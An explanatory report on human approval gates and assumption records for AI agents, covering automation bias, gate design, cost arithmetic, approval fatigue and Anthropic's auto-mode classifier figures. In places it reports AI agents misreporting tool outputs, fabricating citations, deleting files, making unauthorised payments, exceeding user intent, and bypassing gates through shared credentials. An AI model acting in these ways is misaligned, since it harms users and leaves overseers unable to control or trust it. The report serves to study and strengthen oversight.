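# Approval gates and assumption records in professional decisions made with AI

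## What approval gates and assumption records are meant to prevent

An approval gate is a point at which work cannot proceed until an authorised person accepts, changes or rejects it. An assumption record is a structured list of the statements that a piece of work depends on but has not established. Both keep a person in charge of work that an AI system does in part or in full. They matter more now that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, can edit files, run commands and send messages, because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read its output. Software engineers in the study behind *What Should I Do?* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in their field, wanted the AI to disclose its assumptions and wanted consequential changes to wait for human sign-off.

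Suppose an AI drafts a valuation of a private company that is up for sale. The draft is long and well written, and it gives a single figure. A professional valuer corrects a few sentences and signs it. The figure depends on a forecast in which revenue grows at a certain rate for years, and a small change in that rate would change the figure a lot. The AI supplied the rate and the valuer read past it, so nobody discussed it. If the rate is wrong, the buyer will pay the wrong price, relying on the valuer's signature.

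### The two controls

The reviewer is the person who decides at an approval gate. The valuer's signature is a gate only if the firm cannot send out the report without it; otherwise it is a formality. The reviewer may approve the AI's plan before it starts the job (plan approval), or approve a single step before the AI takes it, such as e-mailing the report to the client (action approval). Product designers use "gate" more loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "soft gate", where the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and lets the user undo the action, and a "hard gate", where the agent must wait. Only the hard gate is an approval gate in the strict sense.

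An assumption is a statement that a conclusion depends on but that the work has not established. It is load-bearing when the decision would change if it were false. *HiddenLens* (2026), a paper on software requirements, distinguishes hidden assumptions from two similar faults, vague statements and ambiguous ones. A vague statement is imprecise, such as "revenue will grow moderately". An ambiguous statement has several readings, such as "8 per cent growth", which could be before or after inflation. A hidden assumption does not appear in the text, so careful reading may never reveal it.

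An assumption record lists each such statement on its own line, with its source, the evidence for it, the effect if it is false, and the person who must check it. Designs differ in who identifies the assumptions. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for software architecture, the AI marks what it could not establish, so that plausible prose doesn't hide the gap. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses a short quiz to ask the user which assumptions underlie each step of the AI's plan. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) proposes that the human and AI keep a shared set of premises, each labeled with its status, and settle disagreements about them before anyone acts.

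### Monitoring, audit and explanation

Monitoring means watching a system while it runs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) counts both monitoring and intervening as oversight at run time, and a good monitor may well intervene. But a monitored system carries on if nobody acts, whereas a gate holds the work until someone approves it. If the valuer is ill for a week, for example, a monitored system still sends the report.

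Monitoring and approval gates can work together. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then halt it for a human decision. The protection depends on the trigger firing.

Audits review decisions after they are made. *Guarded Commits* (2026) distinguishes approvals from logs by timing, with approval coming directly before an irreversible action and logs supporting historical review. An auditor who samples last year's valuations may find that the growth rates had no support, and the firm can then change its practice, but the buyer has already paid.

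Explanations are easy to confuse with assumption records because both are text that comes with the AI's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts an explanation of why an output might be right with a practical way to discover that it is wrong. In a company valuation, a paragraph on why discounted cash flows suit the company is an explanation, and it may be true and helpful without stating the assumed growth rate. An assumption record would include a line such as "growth rate: taken from the seller's own forecast, no independent evidence", which gives the valuer something to check.

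### Which errors each control targets

The draft may cite a comparable sale that never took place, a fabrication that researchers call a hallucination. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that agents can misreport the output of the tools they use, so a figure attributed to a real database may still be wrong. Reviewers have to catch these errors mainly at the approval gate, because the AI presents an invented sale as a fact, and there is no reason to expect it among the listed assumptions.

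An AI can use the wrong method or misread the request and still produce a draft in which every sentence is correct. It may value a loss-making start-up with a technique that suits a mature firm, or value the whole company when the client asked about a minority stake. Plan approval can catch either mistake before any work is wasted. An assumption record also helps if it includes a line such as "assumes a sale of all the shares".

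Another kind of error is an action that nobody authorised or that nobody can undo. Mitchell and colleagues give examples of agents that delete files, leak sensitive information or make unauthorised payments. The valuation agent might send its draft to the buyer instead of the seller. Recording assumptions would not stop that e-mail, so preventing this error requires action approval.

The growth rate is a hidden premise, and catching hidden premises is the main reason to keep an assumption record. An approval gate alone is poor at catching them, because the valuer can read every line, find nothing false and sign in good faith.

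### Automation bias and anchoring

Both controls also have to cope with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its silence, despite other available evidence. This bias produces errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights that contained 100 events needing a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for those without it. On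 six other events the aid's instruction contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, so average performance can rise even as a new class of mistakes appears. They made these mistakes even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82 per cent when it was really 94.

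An experiment on prescribing software found the same two kinds of error as the joystick experiment with students, in a task closer to professional work. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people who had no software. The valuer likewise made an error of omission, failing to question growth because nothing in the draft prompted it.

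Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people adjust from a starting value, typically by too little. Even an arbitrary starting value can have this effect. People's median estimate of an unrelated percentage was 45 when a wheel of fortune stopped at 65, and 25 when it stopped at 10.

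Professionals are also susceptible to anchoring. Northcraft and Neale told estate agents different listing prices for the same house, then had them appraise it. Agents who heard $119,900 valued it at $114,204 on average, and those who heard $149,900 valued it at $128,754, according to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*. The $30,000 difference in listing price moved the average valuation by $14,550, about half as much.

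The pull of AI advice looks similar in size. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts made one estimate alone and then another with an AI's suggestion in view. In a regression on the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's suggestion 0.44. The pull grew stronger under time stress. This doesn't prove the experts were wrong, since good advice deserves some weight, but a reviewer who gives the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own is not a fully independent check on it.

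Anchoring can therefore mislead even a reviewer who checks the draft. For example, a valuer who would have estimated growth at 4 per cent might see 8 per cent in the draft, think hard and settle on 6. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, raises the possibility that early advice also shapes how people understand the problem in the first place, by directing their attention to some features of the case over others.

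### The argument for a gate

The claim that an approval gate prevents harm from a given error rests on five premises:

1. The error is visible in what the reviewer sees.
2. The reviewer can recognise it as an error.
3. The reviewer looks.
4. The reviewer is free to refuse.
5. Refusal stops the harm.

The list closely resembles an earlier account by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers roughly the first two premises, and causal power the last. Self-control and fitting intentions affect whether the reviewer looks and whether they refuse when they should. The five premises follow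 a single error instead of describing a person, which makes it easier to identify where a particular gate failed.

An assumption record supports the first two premises. It states the growth rate and helps the valuer see that the rate is doubtful by giving its source, the evidence and the effect if the rate is wrong. It does not make a tired reviewer more likely to read it or a frightened reviewer more likely to refuse approval.

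Premises two to five hold if the firm's best valuer reads every page, can spot an unrealistic growth rate at once, can refuse without consequences, and must sign everything before it leaves the firm. But if the draft shows only yearly revenue totals for each of several divisions, and the growth rate is in a spreadsheet she never receives, she may still sign, and the gate will not have prevented the error.

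An approval gate also fails if the software doesn't wait for the reviewer's decision. Suppose instead that the rate is on the first page, and the reviewer sees it, objects and clicks "Reject", but the software already sent the report to the client when the AI finished the draft. The gate has again stopped nothing, although this time the firm's files show that she reviewed the report and rejected it.

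Both failures are plausible. On visibility, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies agents whose next step looks harmless but completes a harmful sequence. Its redesigned approval screens brought no improvement on violations that depended on several intermediate steps, though only 20 volunteers used each version. On the last premise, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that carried out the protected action after the reviewer chose "Reject". Jarmak reports a related failure in her own approval queue, where missing components let scripts bypass the step that should have waited for a person.

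The middle premises are that the reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation, looks for one and is free to refuse it, and their failures are less visible. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, points out that when an AI gives a finished recommendation, the human has to be able to recognise a bad one. In his experiments, people were especially prone to accept wrong recommendations when the decision was hard. Whether reviewers look depends partly on their other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue where requests keep coming. Sterz and colleagues observe that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

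A little arithmetic shows how these weaknesses combine. Let *p*₁ be the share of errors that are visible to the reviewer, *p*₂ the share of those that the reviewer can recognise, and so on, each figure counting only errors that have passed the earlier stages. If we leave aside lucky rejections, the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects, is

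*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄,

and the share of errors whose harm the gate prevents is that product times *p*₅. If every figure is 0.9, the catch rate is about 66 per cent and the gate prevents the harm from about 59 per cent of errors. If any figure is zero, the gate prevents nothing, however good the others are.

Reviewers do sometimes reject a faulty proposal by luck. A reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate, but also a false rejection rate (the share of sound proposals rejected) of 100 per cent, and the firm would never deliver a valuation. The stages can also affect one another. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These findings are self-reports rather than measures of what participants knew, but they suggest that if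 a firm makes refusal impossible, its reviewers may also stop trying to understand the work.

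## How an approval gate is built and when it is worth its cost

An approval gate has seven parts: a trigger that stops the work, an object to be approved, a reviewer, the responses the reviewer can give, the evidence that comes with the request, a mechanism that enforces the decision, and a record of the decision. A weakness in any part can make one of the five premises false. Even a well-built gate takes time and holds up some sound work, so it is worth using only if it prevents enough harm to justify the delay.

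In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems from public documents and found that 15 pause while running to ask for a person's approval. They compare these gates on six dimensions: what the user approves, how broad each approval is, what triggers the request, which answers the user can give, how the system limits the number of requests, and how much information it shows. These dimensions don't cover who reviews the request, how the software enforces the answer, or what it records.

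### Trigger and object

The simplest rule is to require approval for every action, which is the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's Codex lets its agent work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and requires approval only when the agent needs to reach outside it. Other systems require approval when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, when estimated risk passes a threshold, or when the agent's confidence drops too low.

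The narrower triggers miss some problems. A pattern list misses any harmful command that nobody thought to put on it, and a confidence trigger misses errors the agent is sure about. In the valuation example, the AI presented its growth rate without expressing doubt, so a gate triggered only by doubt would have let the draft through.

Most of the gates that Wang and colleagues examined request approval for a single command or call. Some systems instead group related actions into one request, present a whole plan, show the changes to a file, or request a wider permission such as access to another folder.

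An approval request has to define exactly what is being approved. If the valuer approves "send the report", she hasn't specified which draft to send or to whom, and the AI could alter the draft after she has read it. *Guarded Commits*, a proposed design for approvals before irreversible actions, stores a hash of the approved file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the system blocks the action.

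### Reviewer and responses

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for drafting scientific papers with AI in which only the "manuscript owner", the researcher who answers for the paper, can approve anything. Other AI models may review the draft and recommend changes, but the owner can override them. This makes responsibility clear, but it leaves the last check to someone who presumably wants the paper finished.

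Many agents let the reviewer only allow or deny an action. The most common variant can also remember the answer, as with Claude Code's "always allow". That saves time, but each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit an action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plans. In Paper Pilot, the owner can approve, approve with minor edits, ask for a revision or reject.

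These options affect how often people refuse and what they lose by refusing. Suppose the valuer thinks growth should be 5 per cent instead of 8. If she can only approve or reject, she must throw out a largely sound report or sign one she disagrees with. An edit button lets her fix the rate, but the edited report is a new version that nobody has approved yet. *Guarded Commits* handles this by recording the original file, the edit and the result together, and allowing only that result to go out.

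### Rejection criteria fixed in advance

A reviewer who decides case by case what is unacceptable can gradually start accepting whatever reads well. Jha and colleagues therefore give each of Paper Pilot's eight gates a list of "no-pass criteria", conditions under which the work cannot go ahead. The gates cover the paper's scope, literature, methods, evidence and claims, then disagreements with the AI reviewers, each finished section, and the final release. At the evidence gate, an unsupported number or an untraceable figure blocks the draft. The claims gate blocks fabricated results and unsupported comparisons.

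The criteria apply to revisions too. If an edit adds a number or comparison, the system must check the changed text again. An edit fails if it presents an assumption as a fact. Otherwise, an unsupported claim could enter an approved section during what looks like polishing.

A valuation firm could adopt a similar rule that blocks any report whose growth rate comes only from the seller. The valuer then has to check whether an independent source exists, which is easier than judging whether 8 per cent is reasonable. A written rule might also make refusal easier for a junior valuer, who can point to it instead of arguing with a partner. But a written rule doesn't prevent errors that nobody foresaw, and some of Paper Pilot's criteria, such as the one against overclaiming, still require judgement.

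Jha and colleagues tested the rule on citations. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, four real papers and asked for a literature review covering six topics, with at least one citation for each, though none of the papers supported the last two topics. Without the rule, the models fabricated up to 25 per cent of their citations and never pointed out a gap in the evidence. When instructed to use only the supplied papers and mark gaps, they fabricated no citations and marked the missing evidence.

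Software scored all 90 drafts by checking their citations against a public archive, so the result doesn't depend on another AI's opinion. The experiment shows that a clear rule can improve the drafts that reach a gate. Because no human reviewer took part, it doesn't show whether people at the gate would apply the rule consistently.

### Evidence, enforcement and the record

Approval requests range from showing almost no evidence to giving a full account of the change. ChatGPT Actions, which let ChatGPT call outside services, may show only a prompt to allow an action. Claude Code displays the command, which is most useful to programmers. Other systems add an explanation of the risk or a comparison of the old and new versions of a file. Wang and colleagues observe that requests to approve plans and file changes show the most detail, while requests to approve single commands, which are far more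 common, usually show one line of raw text.

*Guarded Commits* describes a system in which the evidence is part of the approval. Each gate specifies in advance what the reviewer must see. For a program change, that might be the altered code, the test results and the relevant policies. The system freezes this material at the time of the decision and stores it in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, along with the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, and the version of the policy in force. Someone investigating a bad approval can then examine the evidence the reviewer had.

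The ledger also takes part in enforcement. Before an irreversible action runs, a separate piece of software, the adapter, checks four conditions:

- The steps that the agent actually took passed through the right kind of gate.
- The decision belongs to the current case and was valid under the policy that applies to it.
- The object is identical to the one that the reviewer approved.
- Any reused approval or automatic rule that replaced a human decision meets its own conditions.

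An approval can be reused only if the policy and the relevant facts match those of the earlier case and the earlier reviewer has the authority the new case requires. If any check fails, the action waits.

The gate works only if the adapter alone holds the credential, the password or key that makes the action possible. An agent with its own copy can bypass the gate. This is a practical weakness, because coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's credentials when they run commands. Paper Pilot's enforcement is weaker still, since it relies on instructions to the model and on the owner's discipline, with no software to block an unapproved claim.

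*Guarded Commits* acknowledges that even a perfect ledger can show that an authorised person approved a particular file on particular evidence, but not that the person was right. The evaluation used past records and artificial workflows, so it supports the design's feasibility more than its benefits in daily use.

### Whether agents carry out the decision

A gate must stop denied work and let approved work finish. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* tested both requirements with three AI models in a simulated online shop, where the actions included cancelling orders and changing addresses. Each model faced 100 cases twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The researchers checked the shop's records for changes rather than relying on the models' own accounts.

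The models completed 293 of 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 denied ones. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. In one failure, a model cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. In another, the model stopped to point out a price difference that a customer might well have wanted to know about.

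These results are encouraging for refusal, but they don't estimate everyday failure rates. The researchers chose cases where they expected trouble, and no violations in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7 per cent for each model. Restating the exact approved action seemed to help GPT-6.1-Sol, which completed 150 of 150 runs on a matched set of tasks, up from 142. The improvement could be chance, because those runs covered only 30 different tasks.

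The software around the models caused larger failures. CrewAI, a framework for running agents, lost 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed paused work. It had saved the approvals but did not requeue the approved steps, and fixing the code restored all 672. Google's Agent Development Kit dropped one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in the same reply.

An approval can also become outdated before the software acts on it. In a banking test with the framework Agno, the user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead in all four such runs. The software therefore has to store the conditions with the approval and check them again when it acts. Testing the "Reject" button is just as important, since some n8n workflows ignored it.

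### The value of a gate per case

Suppose that a gate does enforce its decisions. Its average value per case is then

*V* = *p*·*c*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*D* − *R*.

Here *p* is the probability that a proposal is wrong, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, *f* the false rejection rate, *D* the cost of rejecting a sound proposal, and *R* the cost of one review. The first term is the loss the gate prevents, the second is the cost of rejecting sound proposals, and the third is the cost of review, which applies to every proposal.

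In this example, an agent prepares payments to suppliers. One payment in 100 is wrong, a wrong payment costs the firm 5,000, a false rejection costs 100 in delay and rework, and a review costs 4. These values and the two reviewers in the table are illustrative. Measured catch rates vary widely with the task and the people.

| Per payment (illustrative) | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
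| Catch rate | 70% | 5% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 1% |
| Loss prevented | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Cost of false rejections | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Cost of review | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Value of the gate** | **+21.1** | **−2.5** |

The same gate gains 21.1 per payment with the careful reviewer and loses about 2.5 with the inattentive one. In practice, inattentive reviewers may also be quicker. If each of their reviews costs less than about 1.5, the gate at least breaks even by this calculation, but it still lets through 95 per cent of the errors, and managers may believe they have a real check.

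Most of the careful reviewer's rejections are still mistaken. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 are wrong, and she catches 70 of them. She also rejects 10 per cent of the 9,900 sound ones, or 990. Only 70 of her 1,060 rejections, about 7 per cent, are correct. This is because errors are rare, and it doesn't mean she is bad at her job.

Her rejections still save the firm money. For each error she catches, the firm loses roughly 1,400 to about 14 false rejections and spends about 570 on review time, but it avoids a loss of 5,000. Colleagues who see only the delayed payments may still conclude that she is obstructive, and she may start to doubt herself. A firm that judges reviewers by how often their rejections prove right will push them towards approving everything.

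The formula also shows whether a change to a gate is worthwhile. With these values, each additional percentage point of catch rate saves 0.50 per payment, and each additional point of false rejections costs 0.99. Stricter review therefore saves money only if it adds at least two points to the catch rate for every point it adds to false rejections. If a wrong payment cost 50,000 instead, stricter review would be much easier to justify.

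The formula omits some costs. Approved work that the software never completes causes delays, much as false rejections do. A gate may also change how people behave before it. For example, those who prepare the payments may take less care because they expect someone to check. That would raise *p*, and a comparison that held *p* fixed would make the gate look better than it was.

### Who should review, and how many

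It is tempting to respond to a 30 per cent miss rate by adding a second reviewer. If each misses 30 per cent of errors, they seem to miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent together. That multiplication assumes that their misses are independent, so that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error because the first one missed it. The rule that always holds is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed).

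If the first reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors and the second misses 80 per cent of those, the pair misses 24 per cent. In the worst case, the second reviewer catches none of the errors the first missed. This would happen if 30 per cent of the wrong payments looked normal in the approval request because the mistake was in an invoice that neither reviewer received. Even if each reviewer caught all the other errors, together they would still miss 30 per cent.

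Two reviewers are likely to miss the same errors if they read the same summary, have the same training or start from the same AI-generated figure. The second may also check less carefully after seeing the first one's signature. A firm can make shared misses less likely by giving the second reviewer the original documents and hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided.

A second reviewer may not be worthwhile even if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose both careful reviewers check every payment, either can reject it, and their mistakes are independent. Adding the second reviewer raises the catch rate from 70 to 91 per cent, but it also raises false rejections from 10 to 19 per cent and doubles the cost of review. The value per payment falls from 21.1 to about 18.7. With the other values unchanged, the second reviewer is worthwhile only when a wrong payment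 costs more than about 6,150.

Some evidence from software companies counts against requiring approval from outside the team. In a 2019 survey report by DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, organisations that required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes tended to deliver software less well. The researchers found no evidence that this approval reduced the share of changes that failed. They favoured review by teammates, with automated tests to catch problems early.

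In terms of the formula, outside approval seems to have added delay without a visible gain in the catch rate. One explanation is that a board that meets occasionally knows too little about each change. However, the survey found only associations, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. The work also predates AI coding agents. A teammate may now have to review far more code, written by a tool whose habits and blind spots the whole team shares. Local knowledge is still a good reason to choose a teammate as the reviewer, but independence is a weaker reason than it was.

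### Setting gates by risk and relaxing them

No firm can afford a careful human review of everything an agent does. Setting *V* to zero gives the error probability at which a gate breaks even:

*p** = (*f*·*D* + *R*) / (*c*·*L* + *f*·*D*).

With the careful reviewer and a loss of 5,000 per error, the gate is worth its cost when more than about 0.4 per cent of proposals are wrong. This threshold rises to about 3.9 per cent if an error costs only 500, and falls to about 0.04 per cent, or one error in 2,500 proposals, if an error costs 50,000. These figures are illustrative, like the inputs, but they show why a rule such as "review anything the agent gets wrong more than 1 per cent of the time" makes little sense unless it accounts for the cost of an error.

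Reversibility lowers *L*. If the agent edits a file and the firm keeps every version, the firm loses only the time it takes to notice an error and restore the old version. A payment to a stranger or an e-mail to the wrong company is much harder to take back. High stakes and irreversible effects are therefore natural triggers for approval, along with unusual behaviour by the agent and limits that the user has set. But an undo function helps only if somebody notices the error in time. The growth rate in the valuation is easy to change until the sale, but it stays the same because nobody questions it.

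Existing systems reduce approval requests in several ways. According to Anthropic, letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84 per cent. The protection then depends on whether the sandbox's boundaries are set correctly. RTBAS, a research system, requires approval only for actions that it estimates to be risky. In its tests, it prevented every targeted attack with a 2 per cent loss of usefulness. Wang and colleagues found no production system that had adopted it.

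A category that looks safe to exempt from review can turn out not to be. *Guarded Commits* tests two rules for skipping review on records of past human decisions. One rule let through changes to a program's documentation. Together with the reuse of earlier approvals, it skipped 8.5 per cent of code reviews, and the human decision had differed in only about 1 per cent of the skipped cases. The other rule skipped short machine translations that came from supposedly low-risk sources and passed automatic checks. Among the additional reviews skipped under this rule, the human decision had differed in roughly 63 per cent. This is not an error rate, because many of the translators' edits may have been stylistic, but it does show that the checks missed much of what the human reviewers cared about.

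Gates can also loosen over time as an agent proves reliable, but it is hard to decide how much proof to require. If an agent completes *n* independent cases without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the payment agent's rate is under the 0.4 per cent threshold, the firm would need about 750 consecutive payments without an error. For actions with a loss of 50,000 it would need about 7,500, so the gates on the riskiest actions should be removed last.

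Those counts are accurate only if someone notices the errors. With the inattentive reviewer, who catches 5 per cent of errors, an agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong appears to get only one in 2,000 wrong. The firm would then relax the gate because the reviewer had missed most of the errors. An expert can get a more accurate figure by re-checking a random sample of approved payments against the original invoices. The firm should also restart the count when it changes the AI model or gives the agent a new kind of task, since past reliability may not carry over.

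## Why reviewers approve what they should reject

The inattentive reviewer in the payments example caught an illustrative 5 per cent of errors, and people in a large experiment by Anthropic did about as badly after answering 50 or more approval requests. The third premise of the argument for a gate, that the reviewer looks, often fails. Reviewers stop looking because requests pile up, because real errors are rare and because they have deadlines. Long reliance on a machine may also weaken the skill they need to judge its work.

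### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is reviewers' tendency to check requests less carefully as they accumulate. Each request interrupts the reviewer, most requests are harmless, and approving is the fastest way back to work. After enough requests, reviewers click "Approve" out of habit, much as clinicians come to dismiss alerts in hospital software.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm. The vendor recorded what each tester did.

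Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If the testers who clicked fastest also went through the most requests, differences between testers explain part of the drop.

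Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, since testers who had barely started still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, or cared little about code that wasn't theirs. Some may have read the command and not seen the danger, in which case the second premise failed rather than the third. The experiment recorded only the click, so it can't separate these explanations.

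Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate AI model) checks actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped.

If the classifier and the testers had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, about 5 per cent. As with the two payment reviewers, the errors that one check missed were harder for the other to catch.

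### Approval rates in everyday use

Outside the experiment, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones will still approve 99.9 per cent, almost the same as a reviewer who approves everything.

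Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans, or at least don't approve them by reflex. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users find errors.

Many users remove the gate. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands through automatically. Many of these rules cover every program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

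Removing the approval gate can cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Users who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records in which experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have replaced approval with monitoring, which can work well when mistakes are visible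 and reversible.

### Limits of the Anthropic figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, which probably made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect.

More seriously, Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers. Without it, we can't tell whether the people who refused the dangerous command had recognised it or just refused a lot of requests, and we can't calculate how much their review helped. For ordinary users, the everyday figures give a rough upper limit on this rate. If users reject 3 per cent of all requests and nearly all requests are sound, they can't be rejecting much more than 3 per cent of the sound ones.

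The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The company wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

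Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

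On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still choose to approve every action themselves. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise customers had not yet switched. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

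### When errors are rare

Suppose one approval request in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 50 a day. She meets a dangerous request about once every 20 working days. In between, approving is always right, so she learns from experience that reading the requests changes nothing. If she misses the dangerous one and the damage takes weeks to appear, she may never connect the damage with her approval.

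Reviewers do better when bad proposals are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

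That catch rate is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but rarity is only one possible reason for the difference. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, had no other task to finish and made only 18 decisions. The two experiments also had different definitions of failure. For example, 30 of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach, though many travellers would welcome it.

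Yan also tested a design with fewer requests. For another group, an AI model approved 8 harmless actions itself and left the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the actions that went too far, so removing the harmless requests brought no visible improvement. Eighteen requests may be too few for fatigue to set in.

A third group wrote standing rules for types of action, such as spending money, before the day began. They mostly chose "ask me". When the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3 per cent for the people who judged every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

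In longer sessions, sending fewer requests could help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that a system that asks for more approvals can be less safe than one that asks for fewer. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Let *r* be the share of dangerous actions that a filter sends to the reviewer. If the reviewer catches a share *c*₁ of errors when requests are few and *c*₂ when they are many, the filter prevents more harm when

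*r* × *c*₁ > *c*₂.

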